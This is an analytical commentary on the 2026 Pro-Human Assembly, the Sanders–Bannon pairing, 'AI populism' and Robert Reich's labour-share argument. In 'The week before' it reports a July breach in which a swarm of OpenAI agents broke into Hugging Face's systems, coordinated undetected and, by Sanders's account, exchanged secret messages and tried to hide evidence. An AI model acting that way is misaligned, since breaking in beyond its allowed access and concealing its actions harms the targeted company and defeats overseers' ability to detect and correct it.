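# Commentary on "AI populism" and left–right alliances against AI after Sanders and Bannon appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly

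## The Pro-Human Assembly and the articles written about it

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit advocacy group, held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. At the one-day conference on artificial intelligence (AI), politicians, union leaders, clergy, actors and bereaved parents asked for tighter control of AI and the companies that build it. Two speakers, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, drew most of the press attention.

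Sanders, an independent from Vermont who aligns with the Democrats, is the best-known socialist in American politics. Bannon worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, was a White House strategist in Trump's first term and now hosts the *War Room* podcast. He remains a Trump ally but has broken with the president's approach to AI. According to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026), he blames technology companies for Trump's unwillingness to regulate.

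The idea of pairing Sanders with Bannon was already months old. In late April, Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss the dangers of AI. One of them was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who spoke of a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" that he had watched emerge over five months. He said it was a joke he shared with his wife, in remarks quoted in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). In September, Tegmark was master of ceremonies when Sanders and Bannon both spoke.

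### The organiser and its 33 principles

The institute dates from 2014. The *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* also lists among the founders Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, now the institute's president and chief executive. They set out to reduce very large risks from new technologies, especially advanced AI and biotechnology. Some of the money came from the technology industry. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 and sat on the board, and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Both figures come from a hostile source, Joseph Kishore's World Socialist Web Site column *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026).

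In 2026 the institute turned to mass campaigning. In February it began advertising in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million. On 4 March it published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that a coalition of religious, conservative, labour and progressive groups had drafted in workshops and ratified in New Orleans. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), presented the list as the definition of a "pro-human movement".

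The principles fall under five headings. Under "Keeping Humans in Charge", the signatories call for a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in all areas. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories also want every powerful system to have an off-switch, and they want no system built that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

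"Avoiding Concentration of Power" covers the economic demands: no AI monopolies, no bailouts for AI companies, broad sharing of the gains, and democratic support for decisions about how AI changes work. The principles on "Protecting the Human Experience" deal mostly with chatbots and children. Companies would have to test chatbots before release, as drug makers test medicines, for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Under "Human Agency and Liberty," the signatories reject legal personhood for AI systems and claim rights over personal data. The last group, on accountability, would make developers liable for defects and impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

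Some of this is close to statutory language. Other principles, such as the one that AI developers should prioritise "authentic value", would need a lot of work before a court could apply them. The list also names no agency, bill or foreign country, so people who favour an act of Congress, a presidential order or a treaty can all endorse every line. That probably helped the institute collect such an odd mix of signatories, including Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The declaration's website now puts the total at 908 individuals and 313 organisations.

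The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and added its own demands, including broader collective bargaining and a voice for workers in AI research and development. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

### The week before

In the week before the assembly, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked for OpenAI, announced that he had quit its rival Anthropic over safety fears. Reuters reported that one of his reasons was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

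New details were also coming out about a security breach in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. In the Bloomberg report *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) wrote that the agents collaborated and went undetected. Sanders gave a more dramatic version at the assembly, describing more than 1,000 agents, 70,000 secret messages that he said investigators had uncovered, and an attempt to hide the evidence. Shepard and Birnbaum gave neither figure.

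Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay promising to slow work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could study the dangers. He cited the July breach and the growing ability of AI systems to improve themselves, and he asked for transparency rules and outside audits. His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay. Reuters reported that AI-related shares fell worldwide on Monday.

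Trump responded on Sunday, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he conceded that "we can put guardrails", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). On Monday he responded more harshly, calling the existential fears "a hoax" and ruling out new federal limits.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, took a milder line. He told CNN that a moratorium or an emergency session of Congress would let China win the AI race, and said the companies were responsible for policing safety. Shepard and Birnbaum also quoted him as saying that lawmakers would "potentially" have to impose guardrails, given time. The House, however, was about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

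### The day at the Marriott Marquis

The institute held the invitation-only assembly at the Marriott Marquis hotel, and the public affairs channel C-SPAN broadcast it live. Several hundred people attended, according to a *New York Times* count cited in *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

Members of Congress from both parties spoke. The Democrats included Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Senator Richard Blumenthal. The Republicans included Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Representative Chip Roy, a leader of the hard-right House Freedom Caucus. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA represented organised labour. Amy Kremer also spoke. She leads Humans First, whose predecessor organised the rally near the White House before the attack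 on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Much of the programme had little to do with party politics. In a panel on children's safety, two parents described harmful conversations their children had with chatbots before dying by suicide. The actress Ashley Judd spoke about bias against women in AI systems, and experts from the institute spoke about automated weapons. The advance list in *Scoop*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), also included the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Coxon, who was to speak in person.

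Casar's opening speech drew several rounds of applause, Janssen (2026) reported in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, for *The New Republic*. Casar proposed to "ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control", the purpose of a bill he and Sen. Bernie Sanders had announced on 3 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", Sanders's name for the few very rich people who own or run the leading AI companies.

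Casar also attacked Leading the Future by name. The AI industry funds this super PAC, which backs candidates who favour light federal regulation. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Alex Bores, the group's best-known target, spoke later in the day. Bores, a New York legislator who had championed state rules on AI, lost a congressional primary in June after the group spent millions against him.

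Sanders took up the same theme in the afternoon, asking the heads of the AI companies to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who want regulation. In These Times printed his long speech two days later as *Bernie Sanders on Why Superintelligent AI Is an Existential Threat*. He began by saying that AI might eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and he also discussed lonely teenagers, falling reading scores, mass surveillance and faked videos in elections. He said the worst danger was that AI would surpass human intelligence and escape control.

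Sanders's political argument was that a "handful of the richest people in the world" had made nearly all the choices about AI, and he listed Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel, Larry Ellison and Sergey Brin. He said that Congress had neglected the issue under both parties and that Trump's ignorance of it was "truly embarrassing". He has introduced a bill that would have the public appoint half of the board members of AI companies. He called the companies' promises to slow down a start, but said it was not enough to "ease up on the gas", and he urged Trump to negotiate a pause on advanced AI with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

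Bannon spoke next. He complimented Sanders on "a great job of summarizing the risk", acknowledged that the two of them had "a quite different opinion" of the president, and said that they were trying to rise above partisanship. His account of the companies was close to Sanders's. He said the chief executives wanted the public to carry the risk, including the cost of future bailouts, while they kept the profits. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore." Unlike Sanders, he preferred executive action to legislation and wanted to cut China off from American AI technology.

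Sanders and Bannon spoke on the same stage at the event, but apparently were never on it together. Curi wrote that they "shared a stage" and, later in the article, that Bannon took the stage after Sanders. Shepard and Birnbaum wrote that Bannon appeared "right after" Sanders. Kishore wrote that they were back-to-back on the programme and that Tegmark introduced each man separately. None of these accounts includes a conversation, a debate or a joint statement. "Share a stage", "keynoted" and "appeared" can all describe two consecutive speeches, though the first suggests more contact than there was.

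According to the World Socialist Web Site, the assembly's organisers launched a Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 organisations, which will focus on the state legislative sessions that begin in January. They also started a campaign to "freeze AI" and called a nationwide walkout for 20 October.

### The articles

Most of the news coverage focused on the pairing. Kathryn Watson's CBS News article, *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*, and Barrett (2026), *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, both named the two men in their headlines. NPR first reported, before anyone had spoken, that the two had "joined forces". It then revised the article, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026), whose summary adds that the two men's policy proposals are "far apart".

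There are fewer independent witnesses to the assembly than articles about it. Stan's report relies on Reuters and *The New York Times*, and several pieces are previews. The *In These Times* article is Sanders's own speech under his byline, so it shows what he argued but not how anyone received it. Janssen's piece appeared in a newsletter sponsored by the American Federation of Teachers, which had endorsed the March principles and whose president spoke at the assembly. That is no reason to doubt her reporting, and she was among the more sceptical writers, finding it unclear how the mood in the room would turn into action.

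Opinion writers used the event to make broader arguments. Kishore condemned it, arguing that it helped the far right. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, saw it as a sign that anger at AI companies is reshaping American politics. Common Dreams' *Wanted* (2026), published late in the month, called for an organised movement against the AI oligarchs.

| Outlet and author | Date (2026) | Kind |
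|---|---|---|
| Reuters, Courtney Rozen | 14 September | News (preview) |
| Axios, Curi | 14 September | News (preview) |
| NPR, Maham Javaid | 15 September | News (preview) |
| NPR, Javaid and Huo | 15 September | News (revised version) |
| CBS News, Kathryn Watson | 15 September | News |
| Axios, Curi | 15 September | News |
| Scripps News, Barrett | 15 September | News |
| Bloomberg, Shepard and Birnbaum | 16 September (reprint) | News |
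| *The New Republic*, Janssen | 16 September | Analysis (newsletter) |
| World Socialist Web Site, Joseph Kishore | 16 September | Opinion |
| The Next Web, Stan | 17 September | News |
| In These Times, Bernie Sanders | 17 September | Opinion (text of his speech) |
| Common Dreams | 28 September | Opinion |

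## What "AI populism" means and how Robert Reich argues for it

Journalists call all sorts of politicians populist, from those who want to tax billionaires to those who want to deport immigrants. Political scientists use the word more narrowly, and many follow Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of the far right. His paper *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004) defines populism as an ideology in which society is divided into two uniform and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and politics should express the general will of the people.

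Mudde contrasted populism with elitism and pluralism. Elitists also see a struggle between good and bad groups, but they trust the elite and distrust the masses. Pluralists reject that division. They think society consists of many groups with different interests, and that politics is about compromise among them. By this standard, the Pro-Human AI Declaration is only partly populist. Its ban on superintelligence can't end without the support of both scientists and the public, and a strict populist would not give experts a veto.

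In a 2019 lecture, *Populism in Europe*, Mudde called populism a "thin-centred" ideology because on its own it includes little about the kind of world populists want. They usually take the rest of their programme from a fuller ideology, as Sanders does from socialism and Bannon from nationalism. A short guide from the University of Oslo adds that populists distinguish the people from the elite on moral grounds. They consider the elite corrupt, whereas a socialist can hold that owners and workers have opposed interests even if every owner behaves decently.

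Populists differ most in whom they blame. Economic populists blame a wealthy or corporate elite. Cultural populists blame an educated, liberal or cosmopolitan elite, or an out-group that this elite supposedly favours, such as immigrants. Reich openly advocates economic populism. In *Is It Time For A Populist Revolution?* (2026), a video from Inequality Media, a non-profit he co-founded, he argues that an Iowa farmer and an Uber driver in New York both lack power, and that this matters more than whether they are on the left or the right.

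In a 2017 paper, the economist Dani Rodrik tried to explain why a country gets one kind of populism or the other. Rodrik argued that politicians can more easily mobilise voters along ethnic and cultural lines when globalisation arrives as immigration, as it largely did in Europe's richer countries. When it arrives as trade, finance and foreign investment, as in southern Europe and Latin America, politicians can more easily mobilise voters by income and class. The United States felt both shocks and produced both kinds of populist, and Rodrik gave Trump and Sanders as examples.

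### How the enemy changed

In *A Tectonic (or Techtonic) Shift in American Politics?*, Meyerson (2026) tells the history of American populism by describing how its enemies have changed. His column appeared in a newsletter of *The American Prospect*, a liberal magazine, two days after the assembly.

He begins with the workers and farmers of the late nineteenth century, who blamed their poverty on "robber barons" such as the Vanderbilts, Carnegies and Goulds. In the 1890s the farmers' movement ran its own candidates as the People's Party, whose members were known as Populists. In Meyerson's account, the same anger at economic elites powered Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s. That anger faded after the Second World War because the New Deal's regulations had helped create three decades of widely shared prosperity.

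During those decades, Meyerson argues, the right blamed a different elite. Senator Joseph McCarthy, who hunted for Communists in government in the early 1950s, attacked Ivy League officials such as Alger Hiss almost as much for their elitism as for their politics. He also attacked firm anti-Communists, including the diplomat Dean Acheson and the Democratic presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson, whose status and liberalism made them suspect. George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama, mocked "pointy-headed bureaucrats".

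By the late 1980s this had become a strategy. Lee Atwater, who shaped George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign, observed that Reagan-era conservatism depended partly on redirecting popular anger from the owners of big business to the cultural elite in big government. When Pat Buchanan challenged Bush for the Republican nomination in 1992, he called defeating that elite the central issue in American politics. He lost, but Meyerson considers Trump his successor.

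Meyerson thinks this is now beginning to reverse. He writes that Republicans deregulated business without realising they were creating a new generation of oligarchs, and that cultural populism may be giving way to economic populism. He is cautious about how far the change has gone, calling it a "rumble" and a "hint" beneath voters' more immediate anger at Trump and the cost of living.

But Tom Watson of Georgia, the Populists' vice-presidential candidate in 1896, later turned to attacking Black Americans, Catholics and Jews, so one person could embrace both economic and cultural populism even then. Meyerson's explanation is also incomplete. If shared prosperity reduced anger at economic elites, that anger should have returned when incomes began to diverge around 1980, but by his own account cultural populism kept gaining strength for another three decades.

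### What counts as AI populism

AI populism is politics that sets ordinary people against the owners and political backers of AI companies. Jasmine Sun, a technology writer, defined the term before the assembly, in her April newsletter post *AI populism's warning shots* (2026). She wrote that AI populists see AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", which out-of-touch billionaires are forcing on an unwilling public so that they can lay people off and monitor them. AI populists do not much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them or whether Waymo's driverless cars are a little safer than human drivers.

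Sun's definition treats AI itself as the thing to resist, and Sanders fits it imperfectly. His bill to let the public appoint half the board members of AI companies makes sense only if those companies keep operating. Except on superintelligence, he objects more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. An illustrator who wants no AI at all fits Sun's definition better, but to count as an AI populist in the sense most writers on the assembly use, she must also blame the owners of AI companies.

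Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, doubts that the term adds anything. In a passage quoted in Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, he argues that most people see AI as an extension of an unequal system and expect it to make that system more unequal, so "AI populism" is just populism. Sun partly agrees, remarking that AI gives Sanders a new reason to demand single-payer health care or a tax on billionaires, both of which he wanted long before. If Merchant is right, most of the anger would remain even if rules made AI safe.

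The term is useful only if it leaves out some of the people who are unhappy about AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with Sun, mentions environmentalists who oppose data centres, unions that fear for their members' jobs, social conservatives troubled by companion chatbots, and defenders of states' rights who do not want federal law to override state AI rules. A person could hold any of these views without thinking that the owners of AI companies are a corrupt elite.

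AI safety concerns are mainly about what the systems might do. An AI that escaped human control would be no less dangerous if a university owned it than if a company did. So a researcher who warns of extinction because nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system is not an AI populist, even if she wants a drastic ban. She becomes one if she adds that a few rich executives are risking everyone else's lives.

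Sun describes a violent case in which both ideas were present. In April a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. He had joined an online forum of Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and had written about extinction. He had also called AI executives psychopaths who were "almost nothing like you". Sun says she does not know what motivated him, and that most people in AI safety condemned the attack. But his description of the executives sets a people against an elite, as Mudde described, and an argument about extinction does not need that opposition.

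Opposition to a local data centre is harder to classify. Lehmann (2026), in *Trump Can’t Stop the Populist Uprising Against Data Centers*, treats the protests as a revival of the old fight against robber barons over land, water and political power. Some protesters surely see it that way, but others would object just as strongly to a warehouse that was as noisy and used as much water.

In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) worry that the fight over data centres distracts people from the companies' concentrated power and political influence. (This Sanders is Nathan, the security expert Bruce Schneier's co-author.) They also describe a scenario that helps tell the two motives apart, though they don't present it that way. Demand could shift to small models that run on people's own phones and computers, leaving the data-centre boom looking like the fibre-optic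 bubble of the early 2000s. That would satisfy a neighbour who wanted quiet and clean water, but not an AI populist if the same few companies still controlled the technology.

People whose main goal is to beat China usually put the companies and the public on the same side. When Trump says "whoever wins AI, wins," he treats American AI companies as national champions whose owners are useful to ordinary Americans. But rivalry with China is compatible with AI populism. Bannon wants to deny China American AI technology and also attacks the "oligarchs" who sell it. Some attempts to restrain the companies are not populist. Sun notes that AI gives the Pentagon a reason to seek control over private firms, but military control of a company would hardly give the people power over the elite.

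Voting to cap electricity bills does not by itself make a politician who backs AI an AI populist, because a cap protects household budgets without reducing AI companies' power. She could be one if she also tells people that AI's owners are enriching themselves at voters' expense. The article *Americans Hate AI. Will the Democrats Join Them?* blurs this distinction by presenting the Democratic victories in the November 2025 elections for governor as "the first concrete proof" that an anti-AI message works. Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey had promised to freeze electricity rates, and Abigail Spanberger of Virginia had promised to make data centres pay their own way, but a politician who wants more AI could make either pledge.

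### Reich's argument

Reich's column *The rise of AI populism* (2026) is syndicated, and the *Mining Journal*, a Michigan newspaper, printed it on 23 September. Reich opens with Sanders and Bannon at the assembly and notes that both "lambasted the corporate oligarchs behind AI". His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Fury at a system that people see as rigged against working people is the most potent force in American politics, and AI has become "Exhibit A".
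2. Until recently both parties mostly avoided criticising the corporate rich who paid for their campaigns. Republicans directed popular anger at immigrants, minorities and "coastal elites", and most Democrats directed it at Trump.
3. Americans can now see that corporations have prospered while workers have lost ground. Wages have fallen to a record low of 52.9% of the economy, from above 65% in 1947.
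4. AI is about to cause far more inequality, by making billions for its backers while reducing jobs and wages.
5. The anger is therefore starting to turn on the people who own AI.

Reich writes only that the old pattern "may be changing", and he sees the change as an opportunity that the Democrats could still waste. *US reaches 'tipping point' as 'populist fury' turns on Trump* (Henderson, 2026) reported on 21 September on a column that Reich had published on the newsletter site Substack. On the same day Common Dreams published *Is AI the Final Populist Tipping Point?* (2026), which is probably a version of that column. It opens with the question of whether Democrats will embrace "the new AI-fueled economic populism" or give in to the lure of big money.

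Reich offers no measure for his opening claim that anti-establishment fury outweighs everything else in politics. Meyerson, who largely shares his outlook, ranks anger at prices and at Trump above it for now. Reich's description of AI as "Exhibit A" is easier to question, because a host of the podcast Bankless pointed out in May that AI was rising quickly among voters' concerns but still ranked only 29th. AI could matter more than that ranking suggests if voters connect it with jobs and the cost of living, which they rank much higher.

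The claim that both parties spared the corporate rich is about half right. Atwater's remark supports it for the Republicans of the 1980s. A host of *How the Democrats Lost Labor and Found Capital*, a podcast from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, says the Democrats try to appease their wealthy donors and fail to speak properly to the working class, once their base.

But the silence had ended well before AI became an issue. In an interview with The UnPopulist, an online magazine, the journalist John Cassidy recalled the 2016 election, when Trump attacked big banks and companies that moved jobs overseas, and Sanders criticized capitalism from the left. Cassidy said it was the first time in American history that major presidential candidates had run on critiques of capitalism. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, later sued Facebook in 2020 under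 Trump and Amazon in 2023 under Joe Biden. Reich can fairly reply that Trump was gentler on corporations in office than in his campaign. Still, hostility to corporate elites was part of both parties' politics a decade ago, so AI cannot have introduced it.

### The labour-share figure

The most precise claim in Reich's column is that workers' share fell from above 65% to 52.9%. The number is real, but Reich wrongly describes it as "the percentage of the total economy going to workers, as wages". As Nordqvist (2026) explains in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, it is labour compensation as a share of nonfarm business output. The nonfarm business sector is most of the economy, but it leaves out government, farms, private households and many non-profit institutions. Compensation also includes benefits such as employers' contributions to health insurance and pensions.

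Reich says that the remainder goes to "investors, business owners, and corporate profits". Much of it does, but some covers taxes on production and the wear and tear of buildings and equipment, so shareholders do not gain a full point when labour's share falls by one point.

His figure was also slightly out of date. It came from a first estimate published on 6 August, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised it down by the time his column appeared in the *Mining Journal* (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Either number would be the lowest since the series began in 1947, so the revision slightly helps his case. Like Reich, Crosby (2026) overstates what the figure covers, describing it in *A new low for American workers* as labour's share of gross domestic product.

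A more important question is how much of the fall in workers' share of national income happened before AI could have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the whole series up to the first quarter of 2026.

| Period | Labour's share of nonfarm business output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | above 65% | Reich |
| Fourth quarter of 1960 (the peak) | 66.2% | Phillips |
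| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% | Crosby |
| Since 2010 | mostly 54% to 57% | Phillips |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% | Phillips |
| Second quarter of 2026, first estimate | 52.9% | Nordqvist |
| Second quarter of 2026, revised | 52.8% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

By mid-2026, the share had fallen 13.4 percentage points from its peak. If it was in its usual range of 54% to 57% when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between 9 and 12 of those points, or roughly 70% to 90% of the total fall, came before the release. The steepest part seems to have come between 2000 and 2010. The size of that drop is approximate, because Crosby's figure for 2000 comes from a 2017 bulletin and the bureau revises its series, but it is far too large for revisions to account for.

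Writers who look for causes therefore mostly point to factors other than AI. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to globalisation, which moved well-paid factory jobs to cheaper countries. It adds automation and "potentially" AI as more recent influences. *Profits Are Soaring. Workers’ Share of Income Is Sinking* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, blames decades of lost worker power and calls for a revived labour movement. It agrees with Reich about who has gained, but it treats AI as the latest part of an older trend, much as Merchant does.

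Even the drop in the spring of 2026 is weak evidence of AI at work. Labour's share can be written as a simple ratio:

labour share = (hourly compensation ÷ output per hour) ÷ price of a unit of output

The part in brackets is the labour cost of each unit. In its first estimate for the quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 2.7% and output per hour at 1.4%, so labour costs per unit rose 1.3%. The share could then fall only if businesses' prices rose faster than their labour costs, which they did. Productivity growth of 1.4% is also below the average since 1947, which is about 2% a year. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, productivity should be growing much faster.

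### AI, jobs and pay

Reich's prediction that AI will widen inequality combines a claim about fortunes with a claim about jobs and wages, and the claim about fortunes has much better support. Crosby reports from official figures that corporate profits rose 9% between the first and second quarters of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in its revised release of 3 September that profit per unit of output rose 17.8% over four quarters, the fastest rise since late 2021. These figures cover far more than AI companies, but AI is clearly making some people very rich. In July, *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were about to become billionaires or be worth tens of millions, and were looking for ways to give money away.

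Fortunes on this scale also bring political power. In *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?*, Krugman says the political power of today's superrich arguably exceeds that of the robber barons. His examples are Peter Thiel, who bankrolled J. D. Vance's Senate campaign, and Elon Musk, who controlled a significant part of the US government's operations in 2025. This supports Reich's picture of a rigged system whether or not AI has cut anyone's pay.

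Workers' pay has been weak. Adjusted for consumer prices, hourly compensation fell at an annual rate of 3.1% in the second quarter of 2026 and ended 0.1% lower than a year before, according to the same August release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nominal pay rose that quarter, but consumer prices rose faster, at an annual rate of about 6% judging by the nominal and real pay figures together. In their July essay, Schneier and Sanders said that the war between the United States and Iran seemed to be the most visible influence on inflation and energy rates. Workers may be angry about lower real pay whatever the cause, but the cause matters for Reich's argument because a fall caused by oil prices is not evidence that AI reduces wages.

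The evidence on jobs consists mostly of forecasts. Crosby describes unemployment in September 2026 as relatively low. Reich himself described the job losses as still to come in his July column, Reich (2026), *Who’s Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, where he asked who would buy AI products after AI had destroyed millions of jobs and hollowed out the middle class. It is a good question, but it raises a problem for his own case. If most customers lost their incomes, AI companies would lose much of their market, so mass unemployment and vast AI profits could coexist for long only if businesses, governments and the rich did most of the buying.

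Daron Acemoglu's forecast deserves more weight because he is known for doubting that AI will do much for productivity. He told Guggenheim that AI was likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade. At the time, more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures were calling for action on economic and social disruption. Acemoglu can consistently expect both large job losses and small productivity gains. In earlier work with the economist Pascual Restrepo, he described "so-so automation", in which a machine is just cheap enough to replace a worker but barely lowers costs. Prices then hardly fall, so customers have little extra money to spend elsewhere, and few new jobs replace the lost ones. A less impressive AI could therefore be worse for workers than a very productive one.

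Displaced workers can find other jobs, however, so displacement does not necessarily mean lasting unemployment. People often miss this when they repeat the World Economic Forum's estimate that 92 million jobs worldwide could disappear by 2030. In its 2025 report, the forum attributed those losses to a combination of causes, including demographic change and the shift to green energy, and expected 170 million new jobs over the same period.

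Reich is right that AI is concentrating wealth. He also claims that it is reducing jobs and wages, which may well happen, but the national figures for 2026 do not yet show it.

### Why the anger might settle on AI's owners

Workers who lose ground and become angry will not necessarily blame the owners of companies. In a review of research on globalisation and populism, Rodrik calls it surprising that the populist response so far has come mostly from the right. Economic dislocation should have helped left-wing movements that promised redistribution more than it helped nativists, but the nativists gained. Most of the fall in labour's share of income took place in the same years. If that fall alone turned people against corporate owners, it should have done so by 2016, and Trump's populism should have struggled.

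Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* interprets recent polls as showing that AI has become a symbol of a society in which "tech lords" make all the big decisions. It cautions against assuming that hostility to AI must be about lost jobs, electricity bills and inequality, because a cause that makes logical sense has "at best a highly uncertain relationship to popular sentiment".

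Reich therefore needs to explain why AI would direct anger towards owners when trade and earlier automation did not. One possible reason, based on Rodrik's distinction, is that politicians can blame immigrants as a group of strangers, whereas an AI company has a headquarters and a famous chief executive. By Rodrik's logic that should favour class-based politics, though he was writing about globalisation and did not discuss AI companies.

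The executives have also made themselves easy to blame. Sun reports that one of Sanders's most popular videos on AI consists largely of clips of AI executives talking about the technology. Factory owners who moved production abroad rarely predicted on television that their decisions would make whole occupations obsolete. Sun thinks the AI executives' warnings were often honest, but says that messages aimed at investors and recruits can sound terrible to everyone else.

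American institutions may add to the hostility. Precariat Musings claims that people in China are considerably more positive about AI than Americans, despite China's serious youth unemployment. It attributes this to trust, arguing that people in China expect to share in the gains because their living standards have risen enormously since 1979. This explanation is hard to test, and people in China have other reasons to sound positive about a government priority. The same post quotes the columnist Michelle Goldberg's view that Americans dislike AI partly because they know their government is too sclerotic to handle it. Qureshi makes a narrower comparison, noting that most of today's office workers lack the unions that negotiated for factory workers during the automation of the twentieth century.

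This argument supports Reich's conclusion better than his own does. Labour's share of income fell for decades without producing a mass movement against the owners of technology companies. The difference now is that some of those owners are famous and extremely rich, and have said publicly that they expect to put people out of work.

### Wooldridge's "grievance machine"

Adrian Wooldridge, Bloomberg's global business columnist, had made a similar forecast five weeks before the assembly, based on a different argument. In *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, Wooldridge (2026) argues that economic revolutions cause resentment because they disrupt established ways of doing things, make a few people extremely rich, and deprive people of control over their lives. He sees all three grievances among the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed more than a thousand machines between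 1811 and 1817, and among the American populists who fought the giant companies of the late nineteenth century. Britain deployed as many as 14,000 troops against the Luddites.

He expects AI to be worse on every count. Many ordinary Americans did not get electricity until four decades after Edison first publicly demonstrated electric light in 1879, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within months. The new fortunes could run to trillions of dollars. But he considers the loss of control the largest problem. Software now rejects job and university applicants, assesses employees and helps choose military targets. He suggests that it is uniquely infuriating to have a chatbot tell you your work is not good enough.

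Reich's explanation centers on wages, which are secondary in Wooldridge's, so people with secure incomes offer a way to test the two. If Reich is right, well-paid professionals and comfortable pensioners should have little quarrel with AI's owners. Wooldridge would expect many of them to be angry anyway, because a secure income does not protect anyone from an automated rejection. His account better explains the campaigners Qureshi describes who worry about AI companions, since their complaint has nothing to do with pay. But Sun cites a conclusion that favors Reich's account. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey found from centuries of examples that people's attitudes to new technology depend on how it affects their incomes. Weavers fought the power loom because it replaced them, while astronomers had no such reason to fight the telescope.

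Wooldridge also predicts a bigger change than Reich does. He thinks grievance over AI will reshape world politics in the coming years more than anything else, including the movement of refugees into rich countries. That would unsettle populists as well as the mainstream. He asks what Nigel Farage, the British politician who built his career on opposing immigration and is supposedly friendly to business, will do if AI replaces immigration as voters' main worry. In the United States, he sees Democrats caught between technology donors and party activists, and Republicans trying to satisfy traditionalist Catholics, anxious workers and opponents of data centres without abandoning business.

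Some of Reich's evidence only weakly supports his prediction. He says that left-wingers and right-wingers who fight about immigration are "forming alliances" over AI, but his example is that Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley often sound interchangeable, which shows only that they share a complaint. He also counts 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, that local opponents blocked or stalled in 2025, but many of those opponents may have cared mainly about their water supply.

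Reich hopes the anger will push the Democrats to take on corporate wealth. Wooldridge, a historian of meritocracy writing for a business audience, worries more that resentment of AI could create a new type of terrorism, and he thinks governments would be foolish not to prepare for it. Sun had similar fears in April. She described the attacks on Altman's home and the case of Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre expected to bring 300 jobs. Gibson woke to find that someone had fired 13 shots at his house and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

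## Whether Sanders and Bannon form an alliance

Like Reich, several reporters saw alliances forming that month. They called Sanders and Bannon "unlikely allies" or said the two had joined forces, mostly because both were speaking at the assembly.

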